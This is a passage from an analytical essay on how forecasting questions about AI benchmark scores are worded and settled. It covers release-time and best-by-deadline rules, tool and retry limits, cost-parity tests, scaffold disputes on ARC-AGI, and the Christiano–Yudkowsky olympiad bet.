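The other objection to this rule is that it never counts abilities people discover later. Microsoft's modified Medprompt, for example, raised GPT-4's MMLU score from 86.4% at launch to 90.10% about nine months later. A question about what OpenAI would announce should ignore that gain. But if the question was meant to find out what GPT-4 could do, settling at 86.4% gives the wrong answer, and a forecaster who correctly expected the improvement gets no credit.

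### First releases and revisions in economics

Economic forecasters have long faced a similar choice, because statistical agencies revise their figures. The US government first estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the fall to 6.2%, and revisions over the following years took it above 8%. A forecast of a 4% fall was off by 0.2 percentage points measured against the first release, and by more than 4 points measured against the latest figure.

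The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, measures forecast errors against several versions of the economic data, including the first release and the most recent revision. It can do this because the economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a database there that preserves each "vintage", meaning the figures as they stood on a particular date. When they reran well-known macroeconomic studies on different vintages, some findings held up and others did not. Croushore has also urged caution in judging old forecasts against the latest data, because agencies sometimes change their definitions and forecasters cannot be expected to predict those changes. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath creates the same problem for anyone who forecast scores on the original.

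An exchange has to pay traders on one number. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, settles its inflation contracts on the official published figure and ignores any revision after the contract expires. This applies the release-time rule to economic data, so Kalshi's traders are forecasting what the statistics agency will publish.

The comparison has limits. Agencies revise on a known schedule as fuller data about the same quarter arrive, and the revisions can go up or down. Better prompts can be discovered at any time, and a model's best published score can fall only if someone withdraws or corrects a result. Benchmark forecasters also rarely agree on which version of a score to use. After Epoch AI published its review of the AI Digest survey, it raised the result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision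 doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

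## Settling on the best score published by a deadline

Settling on the best score published by a deadline counts gains made after a model's release, which settling at release leaves out. Steinhardt's questions on MATH and MMLU used this rule but excluded systems that had trained on the test problems.

Under this rule, a new prompting method matters only if somebody tries it on the right benchmark and publishes the result in time. For a question with a threshold, the probability of Yes is a product:

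$$P(\text{Yes}) = P(R)\,P(T \mid R)\,P(A \mid R, T)$$

Here *R* means that some system available before the deadline can reach the threshold, *T* means that somebody gets it to do so before the deadline, and *A* means that they publish the result by then in a form the question accepts. If a forecaster puts *R* at 90%, *T* given *R* at 70%, and *A* given *T* at 80%, the probability that the question resolves yes is about 50%. Someone who considered only how good the models would be would answer 90%, and would be overconfident even if they understood the models perfectly.

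### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt set up his contest on Hypermind in August 2021. It covered MATH, MMLU and two computer vision benchmarks. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and about 68%. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google released on the day the question settled. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been around 6 points too high instead of nearly 38 points too low.

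Hypermind's website contributed to the miss by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of forecasters, who didn't have that limit, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Even for that year, they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June and listed possible sources of further gains on MATH. He could easily imagine 8 points from a better method than majority vote, and 3 to 5 points from better prompts for written reasoning. He also expected about 5 points from training on more data. He did not expect all of these to happen, but could easily imagine a total of about 14 points.

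The winning score of 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which gave GPT-4 additional training on maths. Steinhardt's rough breakdown in *AI forecasting two years in* attributes about 11 points of the rise to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He attributes another 8 to the extra training, in which GPT-4 learned from step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. The paper included that training only to make the solutions easier to split into steps. By his estimate, little of the gain came from better prompting of an existing model.

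The same paper also included a method for choosing among sampled answers that beat majority vote by about ten points, but it did not count because it relied on training data that the question's rules prohibited. If it had counted, the question would have settled at almost 80%. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which covered the same date, was 76.3%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 70.71% to 79.53%. The official result was just below that range, while the prohibited one would have been close to its upper end.

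On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% with five worked examples in the prompt, no written reasoning and no search for relevant documents. The Hypermind median had been 72.5% in July 2022. Steinhardt thought this was too low even at the time, since he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing systems would give 74.2%. The final median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right. GPT-4's score had been public since March, so forecasters only had to predict whether anyone would publish a better one by the end of June.

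One lesson Steinhardt drew from the exercise was that obvious gains may go unused because no one has got around to applying them. That makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to predict which benchmarks researchers will bother with. He also suspected that companies use some performance-improving tricks without reporting them, which would affect published scores in ways outsiders cannot identify.

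Having several dates instead of a single deadline reduces the problem, because a late result can still count at the next date unless a newer model has beaten it by then. Microsoft's late 90.10% on MMLU, for example, was in time for the June 2024 date.

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind had done worst. He was grading his own forecasts, and he acknowledged that the comparison covered only two benchmarks. But it suggests that forecasters can predict the best published score reasonably well a year ahead, including the chance that someone will do the work needed to reach it.

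### Whether a calculator was allowed

GPT-4's 84.3% on MATH with code came too late for the contest's June 2023 deadline, but two more deadlines remained. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, readers disagreed about whether such a score could ever count.

One commenter, who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores, said that a score obtained with tools such as calculators could not count. Many maths competitions ban calculators, and the people whose scores serve as the comparison had worked without them. For many problems from AIME, a US high-school exam, a short program can try all 1,000 possible answers and find the one that works. The commenter argued that a score obtained this way would measure the ability to write a simple script and little problem-solving ability. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

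Another reader thought that tools should count, because a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and a model could in theory contain a part that does the same job. The reply was that an exam that bans calculators still allows mental arithmetic, even though the brain can also be seen as a computer. The boundary between a model and an external program is clear enough to write into a question.

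Both positions are reasonable ways to design a test, but the restriction on tools was hard to find. When a reader objected that nothing in the Metaculus question ruled out tools, the commenter pointed to an early 2022 remark in the comments under Barnett's separate question about the best MATH score by 2025. The commenter conceded that the restriction might be missing from Steinhardt's question.

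A forecaster who read only the criteria could reasonably have expected the 84.3% to count, and Metaculus's policy of following the written text supports that reading. The disputed score was 14.7 points above the June 2023 record, enough to affect how well a forecast did. Barnett's own question avoided the problem by luck, because o1 had scored 94.8% by the time the question settled and GPT-4's result with code was no longer the record under either interpretation.

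### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and try to persuade each other. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in general. Some of the 172 questions were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

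By 2025, 38 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

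Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Steinhardt noticed this before the 2024 outcomes were known. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. He attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard of its result, which came out close to the first-round deadline.

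The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not name the systems behind the 2024 scores. The obvious candidate for MATH is o1's 94.8% from September 2024, but the probabilities fit it poorly. According to Steinhardt, the experts' final forecast for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 95%, which would make 94.8% roughly a one in twenty outcome, whereas the Institute reports about one in five. A lower score from earlier in 2024 would fit better. The gap could also arise if the Institute averaged individual forecasts, which can give extreme results much more probability than the group's median distribution does.

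The evidence on MMLU is similarly indirect. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024) was about which company's publicly available model would have the highest MMLU score, and it resolved to OpenAI. Because the question excluded unreleased models and its answer was a company name, we cannot infer from it which score the tournament used.

When a record score exceeds the forecasts, how it was achieved matters to anyone who wants to learn from the tournament. If the record came from a new model, the forecasters underestimated how quickly companies would improve their models. If it came from an elaborate way of prompting an older model, they may have underestimated how much effort people would put into elicitation. The score alone doesn't show which mistake they made, so organisers have good reason to publish the system, method and source with it.

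### Who ran the test

The best score published by a deadline depends on which tests people ran before then. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. The survey limited which systems and methods counted, but it could only use results that somebody had produced.

On RE-Bench, leaving out some problems may have changed whether the settled score was above the median forecast. METR, which built the benchmark, scores each of its seven problems so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, then averages the scores. The best score was 0.61 at the end of 2024, and the median forecast was 1.1. The settled value of 1.13 covers only five of the problems. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its average over all seven would have been below the median forecast.

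The missing problems also affect what a score of 1.13 means, because some problems leave more room for improvement than others. The highest achievable scores listed in the survey ranged from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Depending on which two problems are missing, the highest achievable average on the remaining five could be between 1.54 and 2.03. Epoch AI found that some forecasts were above 1.82, and suspects that those forecasters had not considered the limit.

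OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, keeps changing. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in a July 2025 update and have since rewritten the instructions for a further 10%. Another 10% of tasks depend on live information from the web. A record from December may therefore come from a different version of the test than the one forecasters saw in January. The later correction from 66.3% to 72.6% equals about 23 of the 361 tasks.

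The FrontierMath scores at the start and end of 2025 came from different testers. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of about 25% for o3, from OpenAI's internal tests, but resolved the question using Epoch AI's own results. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. During 2025 the record rose by about 15 points from OpenAI's figure, or 22 from Epoch's. Anyone using the published trend to forecast the next year had to know which starting figure to use.

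The question on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, settled at 80.9%, the best score by a single system. The median forecast was 88%. When Epoch AI counted every problem that at least one model had solved in its own runs, the total was 87%, but this could not count because no single system had achieved it. Combining the models would not necessarily reach 87%, since the combined system would still need a way to choose the correct solution without seeing the answers.

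The survey was still of some use despite these difficulties. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, fairly close to the 80% respondents claimed.

A question writer also has to decide whose reported scores to accept. Manifold's market on the top FrontierMath score in 2025 accepted the "highest publicly reported score", which could include a developer's own claim. Another Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, relied on AI Digest instead. The two markets appear to cover the same question, but they could have settled differently if a company had announced a higher score that Epoch AI could not reproduce.

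Independent checks can show that a developer's figure is reliable. Khanna, Rastogi and colleagues reported preliminary tests in which o1's accuracy on MATH matched OpenAI's 94.8%, which supports that figure as a credible claim about MATH. On altered versions of the problems, o1 scored 86.5% with one attempt, which suggests that part of its MATH score depended on the particular problems in the benchmark.

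### When the source disappears

Many question writers name a leaderboard so that they don't have to judge claims themselves. This works only if the leaderboard is still running at the deadline. Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers and ranked them for each benchmark, closed in 2025. The papers remained available, but anyone who needed the best score as of a given date had to search through them.

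Suppose forecasters are asked whether the best TideBench score on a named leaderboard will reach 75% by 31 December. The leaderboard shows 74% when it closes in October, and in November a research team publishes a paper with a score of 76%. A resolver who uses the last archived copy of the leaderboard will choose No, while one who searches the literature will choose Yes. Annulling the question avoids the decision, but a forecaster who correctly expected the November result receives nothing.

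The literature search is closest to the purpose of the best-by-deadline rule, but finding every admissible result takes much longer than checking one page, and the resolver may miss a paper or disagree with traders about whether a claim is credible. The archived copy is quick and easy to verify, but using it in effect moves the deadline up to the day the website closed, without warning the forecasters. If the question writer states in advance which method applies, nobody has to argue about it once people stand to gain or lose from the answer.

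Settlement can also come well after the deadline. Forecasting on the last of Steinhardt's four dates for MATH closed on 29 June 2025, but Metaculus scheduled the settlement for two months later. If a leaderboard closes during such a gap, it is gone by the time the resolver needs it. Interest in a benchmark can also fade before a distant deadline and leave its leaderboard out of date. The best models had nearly solved MATH by 2025, and researchers have less reason to publish new scores on a benchmark that no longer separates the leading systems.

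A source can also remain available while the numbers it publishes change. If results on the original FrontierMath benchmark were no longer available, the creator of an earlier version of the Manifold market on it expected Epoch AI to share them privately. Failing that, he would use the "best guess from public info" about what the score would have been. He thought the same problem could arise with Cybench. This approach lets the market resolve, but traders then have to predict the creator's estimate as well as the models' performance.

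Traders also asked what would happen if AI Digest accepted a score that broke the market's rules on which systems counted. The creator replied that the market would settle on the best reported score that met those rules. This protects traders who relied on the written criteria, but the creator still has to judge which scores qualify, even though the market names a source.

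## Which prompts, tools and retries count

A best-by-deadline question resolves to the highest admissible score, so someone has to decide which methods count. The argument over calculators on MATH arose because the criteria did not cover tools. A list of forbidden methods would have settled that case, but it could not include techniques invented later. The AI Digest survey instead uses a general test that compares the AI system with a person doing the same task.

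### The survey's test

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a market built to match one of the survey's 2025 questions, reproduces the wording. Any AI system counts if it "operates within realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison. People may use tools, scaffolds and any other elicitation on a finished model, under two conditions:

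- The system has no systematic advantage over the people in the survey's description of human performance. Examples of such an advantage are internet access that those people lacked, or automatic grading of several answers when they got none.
- The computing cost is no more than the wages of a human who completes the same task to the same level.

The resolver can also adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that contaminated training data raised it substantially.

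Majority voting passes easily, since 40 short answers to a school maths problem usually cost less than a person's time. Scaffolds pass too, and they can affect scores a good deal. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and then retested key models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, performance improved significantly. One trader on the Manifold market thought that 75% had either already been beaten in private or was within reach with a couple of months of engineering work and no new model.

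The comparison works only if the survey describes the humans well enough. For FrontierMath it gave no human score and reported only that three Fields medallists and an olympiad coach found the problems exceptionally hard. A resolver therefore could not check there whether web search was an unfair advantage. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a human baseline that Epoch AI set up later. About forty strong maths undergraduates and subject experts at MIT, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions and could use the internet. This is some support for allowing search, but Epoch chose those conditions for its own contest after the survey had closed.

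### Several tries at the same problem

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the survey's organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), refused to count the 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had reported for o3 before its release. The score was PASS@5, which means that a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts passed the hidden tests. A software engineer fixing a reported bug does not have those tests, so cannot use them to choose among five fixes. On that benchmark the survey accepted only a single graded attempt.

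The same rule applied to FrontierMath. According to the 2026 version of the question, in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the reason is that people generally judge mathematicians on whether they can produce one correct answer, rather than automatically grading several answers.

Repeated tries can add a lot to a FrontierMath score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted how many problems in the three easier tiers ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved at least once as the number of runs grew:

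| Runs | Solved at least once | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 80 |
| 2 | 34% | 99 |
| 4 | 40% | 117 |
| 8 | 45% | 130 |
| 16 | 49% | 142 |

The system solved 27% of the problems on a single run and 49% in at least one of 16 runs. If every problem had the same 27% chance on each run, 16 runs would solve more than 99% of them, but the system solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Each doubling of the runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it, and Epoch's simple extrapolation suggests that further doublings would add about six more points. The 22-point gain from one run to 16 is evidence of what the system can sometimes do. But finding the correct answer among the 16 required the answer key, and a user without it would not know which one to believe.

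A system may still make many attempts if it chooses among them itself. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts only PASS@1 submissions, according to Manifold, but SWE-bench lists "multi-rollout and review type systems" among its entries. A scaffold can write five fixes, compare them and submit one, but it can't consult the hidden tests before choosing.

On RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning problems, the organisers accepted a best-of-128 score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 separate 30-minute attempts at each problem, and the automatic scoring functions picked the best. This gave 0.61, the record at the end of 2024. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* explains why RE-Bench differs. Its tasks ask for results such as a faster program or a lower error, which the human engineers could also measure while they worked, so choosing the best attempt by its score is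 part of the job for both people and machines.

The human results also use a version of best-of-*k*. The survey's highest human figure, 1.27, is the best of eight runs of eight hours each. The median eight-hour run scored 0.66.

The cost condition still applied, and the margin was thin. The survey put Claude's 128 attempts at about $1,300 and a median human run at about $1,500. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost an estimated $1,500 and reached only 0.39, so it might well have failed. The clause doesn't limit time, so the 128 attempts can total 64 hours per problem, against eight for a person, as long as the machine's hours are cheap.

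The answer also depends on which humans the resolver compares the AI with, which the clause does not specify. Eight human runs cost about $10,000 and the best of the eight scores 1.27 on average, but an engineer at the 90th percentile scores 1.22 in a single run. Binksmith and colleagues point out that hiring stronger engineers for one longer attempt could reach a high score for less money. An AI run that scores 1.2 for $5,000 would look cheap compared with eight ordinary engineers but expensive compared with one very good one.

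The organisers did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI lists it as the score at the time of the forecast for people who answered after o3's announcement. By the organisers' count, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and to 70% by May 2025. Some respondents argued that progress would be fast because the record already stood at 72%. The result for the year was 80.9%, about 19 points above the 62% record but only 9 above o3's score. The respondents' median forecast was 88%, and part of the overshoot may come from mixing the two baselines.

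Something similar may have happened to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and that the best actual score was 74.5%. If the 72% was o3's, the forecast started from a best-of-five score that single attempts first had to match.

### What o3 cost

OpenAI announced 25.2% for o3 on FrontierMath, but the survey listed 24%, with an asterisk because the organisers could not confirm the cost. They estimated that the announced run had cost more than human mathematicians would have, so they looked for the highest score o3 could have reached within budget.

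OpenAI had published a lower score as well as the headline figure. The survey's worked example puts that lower score at 8% and uses these estimates of cost per problem:

| Score | o3 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $7 | $200 |
| 25% | $1,200 | $1,000 |

At 8%, o3 is far cheaper than people. At 25% it is slightly more expensive, so the two costs are equal somewhere in between. To find the point, assume that the logarithm of each cost rises in a straight line with the score *s*:

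$$\ln c_{\text{AI}}(s) = \ln 7 + \frac{s-8}{17}\ln\frac{1200}{7}, \qquad \ln c_{\text{H}}(s) = \ln 200 + \frac{s-8}{17}\ln\frac{1000}{200}$$

Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{s-8}{17} = \frac{\ln(200/7)}{\ln(1200/7) - \ln 5} \approx \frac{3.35}{3.53} \approx 0.95$$

and so *s* is about 24.1%. The logarithm is a reasonable choice for the AI, given ARC Prize's observation that accuracy in searches with an external checker grows with the logarithm of the computation. There is less reason to expect it of mathematicians. With straight lines through the costs themselves, the same four figures cross at about 16%.

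The organisers' first guess at o3's cost also gave 16%. Their settled figure therefore moved by eight points without any new measurement of the model, because they changed their guess at a cost that OpenAI had not published. With the other inputs unchanged, o3 settles at about 21% if the expensive run cost $3,000 a problem and about 18% if it cost $12,000. If it cost $1,000 or less, the full 25% counts.

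Errors of that size are realistic for this model. ARC Prize first estimated that the December version of o3 needed about $3,000 for one of its complex puzzles. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports a later estimate closer to $30,000. The figures do not carry over to FrontierMath, whose problems are different, but ARC Prize made this error even though it ran the test itself.

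The difference between 16% and 24% hardly mattered for most of the survey's respondents, because the record before o3 was 2% and both figures were above the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. But the answer to a yes/no question with a threshold of 20% would have depended on which figure was used.

The 24% is also odd because it is an estimate of what o3 would have scored if OpenAI had spent a little less, not the result of an actual run. A question about the best reported score therefore resolves here to a score that nobody reported. The alternatives are not obviously better. If the resolver rejects every score without a published cost, a developer can keep a record from counting by not disclosing its spending. Accepting those scores would leave the cap with no effect on the runs it was meant for.

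A fixed spending limit is simpler because nobody has to estimate a wage. ARC Prize's public leaderboard allowed a total of under $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 took first place with a score of 75.7% within that limit, while the run that scored 87.5% used much more computing power and exceeded it. But ARC Prize could apply the rule because it was running the test and knew roughly what it cost, whereas an outside resolver reading a company's announcement does not know the cost.

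The organisers' asterisk covered only cost, but they might also have asked whether o3 ran within realistic deployment constraints. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that customers could not get the level of computing power used by the December version. Under a strict reading of "realistic", a score should not count if it needs a setting no customer can buy. A looser reading would accept the setting because OpenAI evidently could run it. The organisers could not have applied the strict reading when they needed a figure in December 2024, because the released model did not exist yet.

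### The 2026 wording

The survey's 2026 edition keeps both conditions and names them. "No unfair and systematic advantage" is unchanged. "Human cost parity" now includes additional costs on both sides, such as renting graphics processors, and comes with a procedure for working out what humans would cost. The resolver ranks the problems by how much a human solution would cost. If the AI solves *m* of the *n* problems, the resolver adds up the *m* cheapest, and then adds the cost of the dearest of those for every problem that the AI failed to solve. With the costs in ascending order as *c*₁ to *cₙ*, the human budget is

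$$H(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i + (n-m)\,c_m$$

Suppose TideBench had only five problems, and human solutions cost $50, $100, $200, $500 and $2,000. If Heron-2 solves three, the budget is $350 for the three cheapest plus $200 for each of the other two, or $750. If it solves four, the budget is $850 for the four cheapest plus $500 for the other one, or $1,350. The budget includes money for the remaining problems because people who work to a limit of $200 a problem also spend that money on problems they fail to solve. Without that money, the humans would get credit for knowing in advance which problems to skip.

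The procedure does not depend on which problems the AI solved. If Heron-2's three successes include the $2,000 problem, the budget is still $750, which disadvantages a system that is good at problems people find hard. When humans fail a problem, the resolver has to estimate how much more it would cost them to solve it. Such estimates are likely to make up much of the human budget on FrontierMath's Tier 4, because its problems are very hard even for specialists.

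The formula also doesn't cover the AI's costs, so whoever ran the AI has to supply them. Google's AI co-mathematician, for example, had no token limit when it solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. The clause allows its scaffold, so whether the score counts depends on how Google's computing bill compares with the estimated fees of very highly paid mathematicians.

The organisers adapted the ban on PASS@k to each question. Under Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, PASS@k does not count because software engineers have no automatic grading of their solutions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number, and Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* applies the ban to each benchmark according to that benchmark's own method. The same market also repeats the cost procedure word for word, but the index is not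 a percentage of problems solved, so there is no *m* to put in the formula.

The criteria also let the resolver include results for a model released in 2026 but first evaluated after the year ends, provided that the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, the scaffold should have been available within 2026. Epoch's February 2026 upgrade of its SWE-bench Verified setup shows why this condition is needed. If the same rule had applied to 2025, a December 2025 model that Epoch tested in January 2026 could have counted, but it would have been doubtful whether its higher score on the February setup did.

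Under the 2026 criteria, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, one of the survey's organisers, makes the final resolution decisions. He also made them in 2025, and therefore kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. With a named judge, disputes about wages or scaffolds will be settled, but forecasters who expect a close case have to consider how Lifland would decide it.

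### Is the script part of the model?

The survey's clause settles whether a score still counts as the model's when a person has written clever software around it. This question has caused trouble elsewhere, most clearly in Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, a market on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. The market would resolve Yes only if someone publicly demonstrated "GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%" of the puzzles in 2024.

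Then Ryan Greenblatt published a score of 50%, reached by searching through thousands of programs written by GPT-4o. The market's title required more than 50% and its description required at least 50%, so traders could disagree even about whether the score was high enough. One trader said that only one more percentage point was needed, and another replied that the market should already have resolved Yes.

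Most of the argument was about the script. A trader called SashaPomirkovany thought that it ruled out a Yes. Someone who reads the question, on this view, imagines giving the model a puzzle with some instructions and getting a correct answer back. The trader was willing to allow a good deal of help:

- converting the grids into text, to get around the model's weak vision;
- very detailed instructions, with different prompts for different types of puzzle;
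- several tries, with prompts that explain the earlier mistakes.

Greenblatt's software went further than that. It selected the 12 best attempts, wrote new prompts that showed the model where those attempts had gone wrong, collected 3,000 more samples and selected again. SashaPomirkovany thought that both the strategy and the system's general intelligence came from Greenblatt. The code sorted puzzles by whether the input and output grids were the same size. It would fail on a puzzle with a seven-sided grid, and only a person could extend it to handle one.

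Sjeyua, on the other side, saw a hybrid in which the script and the model each did something the other could not. Perhaps no script people can currently write would reach 50% without a language model. A script is also static, written once and run many times. Sjeyua saw a few possible explanations for the 50%: the script itself had some general intelligence, it amplified a little that the model had, ARC-AGI was a poor measure of general intelligence, or some mixture of these. Sjeyua thought these were good reasons to resolve Yes, but wavered between Yes and a partial resolution, which Manifold allows.

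The two agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about what "GPT4 solving" means, which the criteria did not define. The sceptic has a point that ordinary readers would not picture 8,000 programs per puzzle. But the list of permitted help is hard to defend as a boundary. If software may try again after explaining a mistake, it is not obvious why it should be barred from doing so with the 12 most promising attempts. Greenblatt's method differs from the permitted kind mainly in the amount of engineering.

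The market's creator, Lonis, had indicated before the argument that a result like this would count, and a trader pointed out that people had bought shares because of that. Lonis then explained that the market followed ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which then showed 42%. A trader answered that 42% was the hybrid solution's score and that the plain model had scored 9%. Lonis replied, correctly, that the leaderboard's rules clearly accepted hybrids. Another trader objected that nobody doubted ARC Prize's rules and that traders wanted to know what this market accepted.

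Following the leaderboard postponed the decision, because at 42% the market did not have to resolve Yes under either reading. Several traders still wanted Lonis to cancel the market and return everyone's money, because people had bet with different questions in mind. Someone also proposed a poll to settle the meaning, but others thought it was useless for the same reason. The market was trading at 28% while the argument was still open.

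Under the survey's clause, only the cost of Greenblatt's software would remain to be checked. The clause explicitly permits scaffolds, and the software had no unfair advantage because it used only what a human solver also sees.

### Questions that ask for a prompt

Some question writers instead ask whether anyone will find a prompt that works. They then have to limit how much of the solution a person may put into the prompt.

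Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* concerns a puzzle in which the player fits pieces made of joined beads into a pyramid. It could resolve Yes only if someone posted, before the deadline, a prompt that led a language model to a correct solution. The prompt had to be under 300 words, and it could not describe the shape of every piece or explicitly ask the model to write a program and try every arrangement. The creator compared the right amount of help to explaining the game to a child with a short description and a picture.

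The word limit is easy to check. The ban on programs applies only to what the person asks for, so a model that writes a brute-force program without being asked would seem to satisfy the criteria. That might not satisfy the creator, who wanted to see the model reason about the puzzle.

The prompt also had to be replicable, so that anyone could submit it and receive the solution. But the criteria did not set a required success rate, and a prompt may work only one time in ten. Traders found other gaps within days. The description gave the limit as 300 words in one place and 400 in another, which the creator said was a typo. Somebody asked whether the model could search the internet. It could, but it had to produce ten or more solutions on request, so that it could not just copy one it had found. The creator had expected such problems and had reserved the first three days for changing the rules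 or cancelling the market.

A market like this gives its traders a reason to look for a working prompt. At one point Yes was priced at 5%, so a trader who had such a prompt could buy shares at 5, post the prompt and collect 100. Holders of No shares don't have to search for anything, because they win if nobody posts a qualifying prompt, whether hundreds of people have tried or none.

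## Settling on whether the capability already existed

Under the capability-existed rule, a market like the Lonpos one could not resolve No merely because nobody had searched for a prompt.

Question writers have applied the rule in two ways. In backdating, a resolver accepts a later demonstration, such as Heron-2's September score, as proof of what an older model could do. In the other method, which requires no demonstration, a named judge estimates the probability that the model could have reached the threshold, and the market pays out at that probability.

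### A bet on the maths olympiad

The best-known attempt at backdating began as a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading maths contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have 4.5 hours to write proofs for three problems, each worth seven points. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance, looked for a concrete prediction on which they differed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano had first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thought a fairly conventional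 theorem-proving program might be enough in a lucky year with enough geometry problems and inequalities.

They bet credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two men had given to the actual outcome:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit if an AI wins gold}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits if none does}$$

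The first amount would go to Yudkowsky and the second to Christiano. One bit means that somebody who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano later said it would also be reasonable to update much less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had predicted slightly different things. They had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest that required developers to open-source their AI systems before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make a prediction fail even if the capability existed, and stood by his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In the original exchange, he suggested that a system could demonstrate the capability on past olympiad problems it had not trained on. Christiano's prediction was about "an AI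 built before the IMO" solving that IMO's problems.

Under Yudkowsky's wording, a model finished in November 2025 could count if it solved the July problems. Christiano thought he would have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. By the same formula, a Yes would then have earned Yudkowsky about 0.68 bits. Christiano also wrote that a version allowing attempts at any past olympiad at any time would deserve a much higher probability, but that this was obviously not what they had in mind.

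Manifold's market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, its traders disagreed about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. One argued that this should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the olympiad it was tested on. Christiano joined the discussion and said that he would judge only on the 2025 contest.

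Another trader on Manifold worried about the deadline. Solutions appear online within about a day of the olympiad, so any model trained afterwards may have seen them. A company could release a model in October and wrongly say that its training data ended in May. The trader also pointed out that the market leaned towards Yes, because only one of the two men had to be convinced.

### What counts as built before the olympiad

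Just before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out what he meant by "built before the IMO":

- Somebody has written the software.
- The computing cluster physically exists.
- Somebody has chosen the software and parameters for the attempt.
- Nobody adjusts the system after seeing the problems.
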